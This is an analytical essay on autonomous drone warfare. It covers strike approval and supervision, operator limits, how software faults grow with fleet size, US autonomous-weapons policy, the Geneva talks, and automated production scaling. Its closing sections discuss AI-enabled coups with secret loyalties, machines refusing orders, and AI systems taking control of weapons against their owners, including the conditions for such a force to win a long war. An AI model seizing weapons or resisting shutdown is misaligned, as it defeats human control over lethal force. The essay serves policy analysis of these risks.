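To approve a strike, a person needs a live picture of the target, a link that works until they decide, and time to judge what the picture shows. If each decision takes two minutes, 30,000 strikes a day take 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 125 people. If half of the strikes came within one hour, the army would need 500 people deciding at once. Launching and flying the drones takes thousands of people, more than approving the strikes does, so software could take over much of the flying while people still approved each strike.

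Human approval of strikes can also become a formality, for example if a person has only two seconds to accept each target that software suggests. Ukraine's battlefield system already uses software to pick out possible targets in drone video.

Supervision means that the machine picks a target and attacks unless a person stops it. The supervisor needs a link until the moment of impact and enough warning:

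warning time > time to notice + time to decide + delay in the link

Small drones give a human supervisor very little time to catch mistakes. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). At an assumed 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. A supervisor might catch one drone's mistake in that time, but would miss most mistakes if ten drones attacked together. A drone that circles for five minutes before it attacks is much easier to supervise.

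Limits set before launch can cover the area, the period, the type of target and the number of attacks. They need no link after launch, so they still work under jamming, but the commander has to predict who will be in the area. If a civilian vehicle enters the area once every five hours on average, the chance that at least one enters is about 10 per cent in half an hour and 63 per cent in five hours. The commander therefore has much tighter control over the same software when it may attack for half an hour than when it may attack for five hours.

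### The operator limit

The number of strikes an army can attempt each day is

strikes = the smaller of (machines available) and (crews × sorties per crew)

If each flight uses up one drone, an army with 10,000 crews each making three flights a day can use 30,000 drones a day. Producing drones faster than that does not increase the number of daily flights unless the army finds more crews or each crew can launch more drones.

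| Machines per day | Crews | Sorties per crew | Strikes attempted | Machines left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 40,000 | 13,334 | 3 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 0 |

Greater autonomy would help in the way the last row shows, by letting each crew fly more sorties.

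It is hard to tell from real figures which limit an army has reached. Russia launched about 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026, or 10,000 a day, and had 87,000 people in its drone forces, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits*. If each crew flew three sorties a day, about 3,300 crews could have launched all the drones. Even with four people in each crew, they would need only about 13,000 people. The rest may repair drones, scout or bring up supplies, or the crews may fly far fewer than three sorties a day.

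Ukraine launched one and a half times as many, roughly 15,000 a day, while its reported FPV output for 2026 averages 21,900 to 24,700 a day. A shortage of crews could explain the gap, but so could drones that broke, were used in training or went into storage, or a rise in output later in the year. The clearest case of too few operators is much smaller in scale. The robot battalion that Korshak visited had more robots than it could staff.

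### Why attrition might erode human control

Attrition gives armies reasons to reduce human control even if none of them wants to. Factories build more drones than crews can fly, and jamming cuts the links crews depend on. An army that needs fewer human decisions can then strike more often, and its rival has to reduce human control too or lose soldiers faster.

Suppose two armies each have 10,000 crews and receive 60,000 drones a day. In the first army, pilots fly every drone, and each crew can launch three a day. If 10 per cent of those 30,000 drones hit, the army gets 3,000 hits. In the second army, software finds and attacks the targets, so each crew can launch six drones a day. If 7 per cent of those 60,000 drones hit, the army gets 4,200 hits. The second army gets more hits than the first as long as its hit rate is above 5 per cent.

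The result reverses if each army receives only 30,000 drones a day. The pilots still get 3,000 hits, but the software gets 2,100. This reason to give up human control therefore applies only when an army has too few crews to fly all its drones. Jamming can create a reason in either case. If it stops half of the piloted drones and none of the autonomous ones, the pilots get only 1,500 hits from 30,000 launches, fewer than the software's 2,100.

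An army could respond to a surplus of drones by training more crews. Russian FPV launches rose from 2,330 a day in January 2025 to more than 10,000 in June 2026. People flew most of those drones, so the crews evidently kept up with a fourfold increase. But recruitment has been slower than planned. Russia had 80,000 drone troops at the start of 2026 and 87,000 by the middle of the year, and planned to have 165,000 by the end. Jack Watling, an analyst cited in Re: Russia's *Swarm From The Future* (2024), says that units with uncrewed systems need about as many people as ordinary units, with skills that few soldiers have. More training can therefore postpone the problem for years in a populous country, but for less time in Ukraine, which is already short of soldiers.

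Armies have so far responded to jamming at least as much by keeping pilots in control as by making drones autonomous. In 2024 and early 2025, Russia and Ukraine both struggled to make automatic guidance work and turned to drones on fibre-optic cable, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The cable was simple enough to produce in large numbers, and it gave the pilot a clear picture and full control. But these drones still need pilots, so they don't relieve a shortage of crews, and the cable limits their range.

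One person may also be able to supervise several machines, which raises the number of sorties while people still decide whether to attack. In the example of the two armies, suppose software flies the drones and people approve every target. Each crew could still launch six drones, and approving 60,000 strikes a day at two minutes each would take 250 people working eight hours a day. If human approval kept the hit rate at 10 per cent, this army would get 6,000 hits a day and beat both the others. This arrangement needs working communication links, so the case for removing people from the decision depends much more on jamming than on production.

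A rival also does not have to copy a weapon that makes serious mistakes. In footage from early 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Watling writes that robots without an operator keep firing at dead targets. If one in 200 of the 60,000 daily automatic strikes hit the army's own troops, there would be 300 such strikes a day, a quarter of the 1,200 hits the army gained by using software. Mistakes can also lose an army its allies. In June 2026 the American senator Ruben Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had considered that opponents might deliberately cause incidents to undermine American basing and overflight rights (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

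Armies have the least reason to keep humans in control where there are few friendly troops or civilians to hit, such as at sea or over an enemy airbase. The long-range drones in the plan for the Taiwan Strait would operate in such a place, often without a link to an operator. Under competitive pressure, armies are therefore likely to give up human control there well before they do so along a crowded front.

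### What software decides in Ukraine and Russia

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using drones with artificial intelligence at scale. The systems it described were at very different stages.

| System | What the software does | Status in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Follows a target that a person has picked | In combat use, with errors |
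| Tyuvik (Russia) | Strikes targets that operators have picked, without satellite navigation | Developers announced serial production |
| Swarm drone (Russia) | Finds, classifies and selects targets without asking an operator | 30–50 launches a day, in test groups of two to six |
| GOGOL-M (Ukraine) | Carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and reportedly finds targets | Trial missions, described by its maker and a minister |

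The swarm drone, probably the V2U, came closest to full autonomy. Its 30 to 50 daily launches equalled only 1 or 2 per cent of Russia's daily FPV drone launches in January 2025. The evidence for the GOGOL-M is weaker because it comes from people with a reason to advertise it.

Even guidance onto a chosen target worked poorly on small drones at the time. A manufacturer who had tested it for almost two years called it "raw". The guidance worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but quadcopters often failed to get within range and lost moving targets.

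Guidance on the final approach has since spread to more weapons, while Russia's Gerans have come under closer human control. Some Ukrainian mid-range drones can reportedly identify targets themselves, but that does not show how often crews use the ability. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, in November 2026, activists said armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances but had not been widely rolled out. Because the activists are campaigning against these weapons, they have little reason to understate their spread.

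The evidence up to late 2026 therefore suggests wide use of software that finishes an attack and limited use of software that chooses the target. Progress has been slower than some experts expected. In October 2024 *Swarm From The Future* reported forecasts that Ukraine could make a decisive leap in AI-driven drone warfare within one or two years. Ukraine's monthly strike counts do not show whether a person or a program chose each target, so outsiders would have difficulty detecting a gradual shift to software that chooses targets.

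### How faults grow with the fleet

In American policy, an "unintended engagement" is a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The 2012 version of the policy, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming, false signals, decoys and unexpected situations among the possible causes of failure. Apart from accidental clashes with a rival's fleet, an army has to expect three kinds of trouble, which grow in different ways.

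Larger fleets lose contact with more machines. If a force uses 30,000 drones a day and one in five loses its link, 6,000 a day will crash, fly home or continue the attack, depending on their programming. These losses of contact also come in clusters, because a jammer or a failed satellite network can cut off every machine in an area at once, just when operators most need to intervene.

Random faults are predictable across a large fleet. If each of 30,000 daily flights has a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting the wrong target, the army should expect three such strikes a day, or about 1,100 a year. Because the faults are independent, a day with more than ten would be very rare.

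Thousands of machines run the same program, so they share its errors. Suppose a new version makes every drone mistake a common type of ambulance for a military lorry. If launches are spread evenly over the day, about 310 drones would leave in the 15 minutes it might take a supervisor to notice. In a mass attack, all the drones could already be in the air by then. An enemy who discovers such an error can also exploit it, because a decoy that fools one drone will fool the rest.

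Using several different programs limits the damage, because an error in one of five equally common programs affects only a fifth of the fleet, but each program needs its own testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a program makes fewer than one such error in 10,000 flights, an army needs about 30,000 test flights without any, as many as the fleet makes in a day. It would have to repeat much of this testing after each major change. In a war where jamming and tactics change within a month, the army would be strongly tempted to test new software in combat.

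### American rules

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask an operator for more input. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions off.

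Lawfare explains that the directive, often mistaken for a ban, prohibits no type of weapon and only sets out when one needs additional review. Weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that a semi-autonomous weapon, meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, does not need this review. Many homing missiles are in this category, even though nobody can recall them after launch.

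An FPV drone with guidance on the final approach would therefore avoid the senior review, as would supervised machines that defend a base against incoming drones. A drone that chose which ship to attack in the Taiwan Strait would need approval, and a substantial change to its software could require a new approval. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by wire, so it may not cover fibre-optic FPV drones. Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process.

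In January 2026, a Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the policy's requirement for human judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI. The competitive pressure here acted on suppliers, and one company's refusal didn't determine what the military could buy from others.

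On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a version that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and cites the directive in support. The 2023 text, however, allows approved weapons to choose targets without further human action. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes wider disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the existing definitions.

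A Senate committee proposed putting firmer rules into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Its June draft requires human supervision, a way to intervene or stop an attack, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which would help find shared errors before they spread. The draft still supports wider use of autonomous weapons, and its passage was uncertain. The House version left more to the Pentagon, whose budget request would cut the weapons-testing office's funding by two-thirds.

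Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing for much larger fleets. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November plans for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A full new command requires legislation, though the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The memo also tells the armed services to create career fields for robotics, which would raise the operator limit by adding trained people. The command's mission statement mentions cheap production and "winning the cost exchange" but leaves human control to other policies.

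### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, after more than a decade of talks. The decision leaves open whether any accord would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating limits on killing without human control or accountability, but their proposal failed.

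Most states favour a binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and others that have the technology are reluctant, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

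Governments also disagree about the standard of human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Britain's rules refer to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's refer to appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies whether a person must approve each strike or may instead set limits for a swarm before launch, so a treaty that copied them would leave this unresolved.

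Supporters of binding rules want them before the weapons become too common to regulate. Another reason for such rules is that a limit on both sides could leave neither at a disadvantage if each is removing human control mainly because it expects the other to. Powers that are developing the weapons want fewer restrictions, and they can point to a serious enforcement problem. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting, which an inspector could not see from outside and a government could change quickly.

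Records of target selection, like those in the Senate draft, would let investigators reconstruct a disputed strike, although an army could withhold or alter them. A treaty could instead ban a whole class of weapon, such as machines that select people as targets. Such a ban would be simpler to define but would still depend on trust in the software. States that favour binding rules could also avoid the consensus rule by agreeing on a treaty among themselves. The United States and Russia would be outside that treaty, so each would still have to plan for an opponent without such limits.

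## Armed forces that need few people

The robot battalion that Korshak visited needed perhaps four or five people for each machine. In the limiting case, which no army is close to, software and robots would do nearly all of that work and also run the factories. The size of the force would then depend on how fast production could grow rather than on how many operators could be trained.

### Output that doubles every six months

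Suppose automated factories start by making 10,000 expendable machines a month and double their output every six months. The machines are fully autonomous, so the force can launch every one it builds. The opponent recruits 30,000 people a month, and it takes 12.5 machines to cause one casualty, the ratio that Axe's figures gave for piloted drones in Ukraine. If no casualties return to duty, the break-even output is 30,000 × 12.5 = 375,000 machines a month. The time needed to reach it is

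months to break-even = doubling time × log₂(break-even output / starting output)

The logarithm is the number of doublings required. Here 375,000 is 37.5 times the starting output, which takes 5.2 doublings, or about 31 months.

The human army is largest at that moment. It has grown by almost 690,000, after recruiting about 940,000 people and losing about 250,000. It then shrinks quickly and is back to its original size by month 46. An army that started with 700,000 soldiers would be gone by month 50. Anyone who judged the war by the size of the army would think for two and a half years that the soldiers were winning.

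If the opponent doubles its recruitment, it delays break-even by only one doubling time, or six months. A countermeasure that doubles the number of machines needed per casualty has the same effect. The table gives the months to break-even:

| Doubling time | 12.5 machines per casualty | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| 6 months | 31 | 37 | 43 |
| 10 months | 52 | 62 | 72 |
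| 16 months | 84 | 100 | 116 |
| 33 months | 173 | 206 | 239 |

Countermeasures matter much more if they keep improving. If the number of machines needed per casualty doubles every 12 months, break-even moves from month 31 to month 63. If it doubles every six months, the machines never reach break-even, no matter how many the factories build.

The break-even output is 4.5 million machines a year, less than half of what Ukraine's industry reportedly makes with human workers. The output in later months is much harder to believe, because by month 60 the factories would be making 123 million machines a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the whole world made about 16 million drones in 2025.

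### Has production ever grown that fast?

Doubling every six months means multiplying output by four each year. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a sudden need forced factories to expand, and their growth rates imply these doubling times:

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 times | 5.4 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 4.47 times | 5.6 months |
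| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 times | 16 months |

In two of the five cases, output doubled in under six months, but both times a government had redirected a huge economy. World drone production doubled every 33 months between 2022 and 2025. Denain and Rivière estimate that a comparable surge in demand could shorten this to between 10 and 16 months, which would put break-even in the illustration between months 52 and 84. Ukraine's output of FPV drones has grown faster, doubling or tripling in a year, but that still implies a doubling time of about 8 to 12 months.

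All of these factories depended on people. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in its 2025 note *The Industrial Explosion* that growth could speed up once robots build robots. It estimated that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the same pattern applied to the machines in the illustration, break-even would come after 12 to 31 months.

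Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a more cautious figure using American government tables of what each industry buys from every other. If machines did all the work using 2017 production methods, the economy could double its physical output about once a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder lets production methods change and gives a central estimate of one doubling every four to eight months.

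Those rates apply to an economy already devoted to making more machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains that today's economy makes too little machinery and raw metal to reach them, and Binder expects the transition to take several years. The first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years.

Production of a single weapon can grow faster than the economy because it can take workers, parts and factories from other industries, as happened when the United States turned car plants over to military production. Making 375,000 small drones a month therefore doesn't require explosive growth across the whole economy. Such growth would matter for raising production far beyond that, once it could no longer expand by taking a little from every other industry.

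### What could stop the growth

Most drone parts are plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, according to Denain and Rivière. If each drone carried a 0.2 kilowatt-hour battery, 123 million drones would need only about 1 per cent of that battery output. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to eventually become the main limit on drone production.

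How much the limit on chips would matter depends on what the machine has to do. A piloted drone can use simple chips that many factories make, but one that finds its own targets needs more computing power. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that advanced chip plants are so complex and slow to build that they could hold back the whole industrial expansion. Binder doubted this, since chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail.

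The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* reports that China refines roughly 90 per cent of the rare earth magnets used in the motors of robot joints. Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* adds that hardly any of the heavy rare earths in these magnets come from outside China's sphere of influence. But electric cars already use as much of them each year as 26 million humanoid robots would, so a government with access to this supply could divert a large amount to robots.

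Explosives may be harder to divert. If each machine needs one kilogram, the force needs 375 tonnes a month at break-even and more than 10,000 tonnes a month by month 60. If the supply grew only as fast as Western shell production has, it would double every 16 months, too slowly for the machines to keep doubling every six months.

Energy limits the whole economy more than it limits a drone factory. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. A reader of Forethought's note objected that a factory powered by solar panels has a minimum doubling time, because it must first collect the energy to make its own replacement.

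A few jobs that only people can do would also slow the expansion. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. In the illustration, the factories would reach that point after 26 months, at 200,000 machines a month, barely half the break-even output. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. They may not need humanoid robots to do it. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* calls such robots needlessly costly, clumsy and slow for factory work, and simpler machines are well suited to assembling the same drone thousands of times.

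The opponent can also bomb the factories. Output that doubles every six months grows by about 12 per cent a month. If attacks destroy 5 per cent of capacity each month, the doubling time rises to 11 months and break-even moves to month 56. Attacks that destroy 11 per cent a month stop the growth. A single strike that destroys half the capacity delays break-even by six months whenever it comes. But such a strike is far easier at the start, when half the capacity makes 5,000 machines a month, than at break-even, when half makes 187,500.

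An opponent who expects this growth therefore has a strong reason to attack early. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the leading country in AI might dominate through economic growth alone, but deliberately sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. One commenter on the paper thought that even a small nation could dominate this way with a long enough head start, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. A country that is visibly building an automated army would find that condition very hard to meet.

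### Rulers who need soldiers

A force without soldiers would also change the relationship between a government and its people. In *Forged Through Fire*, political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue that governments gave ordinary people political rights partly because they needed them to fight. Medieval heavy cavalry needed few peasants, so power stayed with the aristocracy. Gunpowder warfare needed many infantrymen, so rulers had to offer something in return, according to NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*. Ferejohn fears that robots and remote warfare weaken this bargain by making ordinary people less important to defence.

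Binder extends the argument to taxes. A government that gets its income from automated factories would resemble one that depends on oil revenue, and could ignore its citizens.

The best statistical evidence concerns older weapons. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traces how 29 military technologies useful for repression spread between 1820 and 2010. Among autocracies with similar incomes, those with more advanced arms than the median were half as likely to become democracies. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender explain that tanks and aircraft made mass armies unnecessary and let a small loyal force hold off large crowds.

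George Orwell argued that expensive weapons favour despots, while cheap, simple ones give ordinary people a chance. By that rule, a $400 drone should help rebels. But an automated system that builds and directs 375,000 of them a month is extremely expensive, and its owner could be the only one able to use drones on that scale.

Many historical cases also don't fit the theory. The Soviet Union mobilised tens of millions of people in the Second World War without giving them political rights. Russia's need for about 30,000 recruits a month has led to higher bonuses and more coercion, but no greater say in government. Costa Rica has remained a democracy since abolishing its army in 1948, as has the United States since ending conscription in 1973. Military service is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for democracy. The theory also explains how people gained rights better than how they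 would lose them, since courts, elections and habits can outlast the wars that helped to create them.

### Soldiers who refuse

Soldiers can also restrain a government by disobeying it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, notes that a government can't treat its soldiers or the people they come from too badly, because the army could overthrow the government or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders, and automation would weaken both restraints.

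In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some soldiers and police resisted, and others carried out their orders half-heartedly, according to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. Robots sent in their place would have held back only if someone had designed them to. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and parliament voted within two and a half hours to demand an end to martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, according to Just Security.

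Refusal to obey gives less protection when a leader needs fewer people. Suppose a coup involves 20 unit commanders, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying. The coup has a 12 per cent chance of success if the leader needs all 20, and a 99 per cent chance if any 15 are enough. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and the troops went in.

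Human armies also carry out coups, as Myanmar's did in 2021. Replacing soldiers with machines could make coups less likely if the machines reliably followed the law, but the danger is that they might reliably follow one person instead.

That danger is central to a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report describes AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties built in by their developers, and a small group with sole access to the most capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an enemy who hacked an automated army would disable its owner's defences and also gain control of the army. Bribing a few generals wouldn't give an enemy the same control over a human army, because the soldiers would still have to cooperate.

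The coup report proposes rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, audits to find hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful systems. For an automated army, this could mean that no single office can change the software. If the defence ministry, a court and a parliamentary committee each had to approve every update, a president would need all three to agree to any change that made the machines personally loyal. But a president who controls the appointments to all three could still succeed, and slow approvals would hinder the army in wartime.

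The machines themselves could refuse unlawful orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether systems that control dangerous weapons can be allowed to disobey as people can, and argues that if they are too dangerous for that, perhaps nobody should build them. But software able to refuse a massacre might also refuse a legitimate order to stop fighting. It would be safer to let the machines refuse orders to attack but not orders to shut down.

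Keeping some human units is a simpler safeguard, as long as the machines can't easily defeat them. The same paper suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their rivals keep people in control too. A rival's soldiers may hesitate in a crisis when a machine would not.

### Machines that answer to no one

Even a dictator's automated army has an owner who can negotiate or surrender. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how people could gradually lose control of automated forces. Governments adopt drones to save soldiers' lives, and human operators command them at first. As the fleets grow to tens of millions of drones, software takes over almost all the decisions, including rules for when to escalate. People lose the ability to understand or stop what they have set up, even though no machine rebels.

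AI systems could also take control of weapons against their owners' wishes. For either kind of force to win a long war against people, four things would have to be true:

| Condition | What attrition equations can show |
|---|---|
| The force can get parts, energy and new machines without willing human help | How long its stocks would last |
| Its output grows faster than attacks and countermeasures can offset | When it would reach break-even |
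| People can't cut its power, disable its networks or regain control of its software | Nothing |
| Its software directs it to keep fighting people | Nothing |

The first condition is very hard to meet at present. Suppose the force in the illustration loses its human suppliers but has stored enough parts for a year at its starting rate of output. Because output is growing, the parts last less than eight months, and production never exceeds 24,000 machines a month. The force would need parts for 3.2 million machines to reach break-even from storage alone. It could last longer if it seized factories, or if it bought parts from people who didn't know who the customer was.

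The second condition depends on the doubling time, the losses to bombing and the number of machines per casualty, all of which analysts can estimate from real wars. The estimates would still be uncertain, because people facing such a force would probably behave differently from an army fighting another army. They might abandon the front, concentrate their attacks on power stations and chip plants, or cooperate with former enemies.

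A force could also do enormous damage without meeting all four conditions. A fleet that escaped control for a single day might kill many thousands of people before it ran out of drones. The equations for a long war are of little use in that case.

The equations don't cover the last two conditions. The launch equation calculates casualties from a given number of launches. It can't show whether an AI system would want to fight people, whether its developers would notice in time, or whether a government would connect it to weapons. Evidence on those questions has to come from tests of AI systems and from government and military decisions about where to use them.
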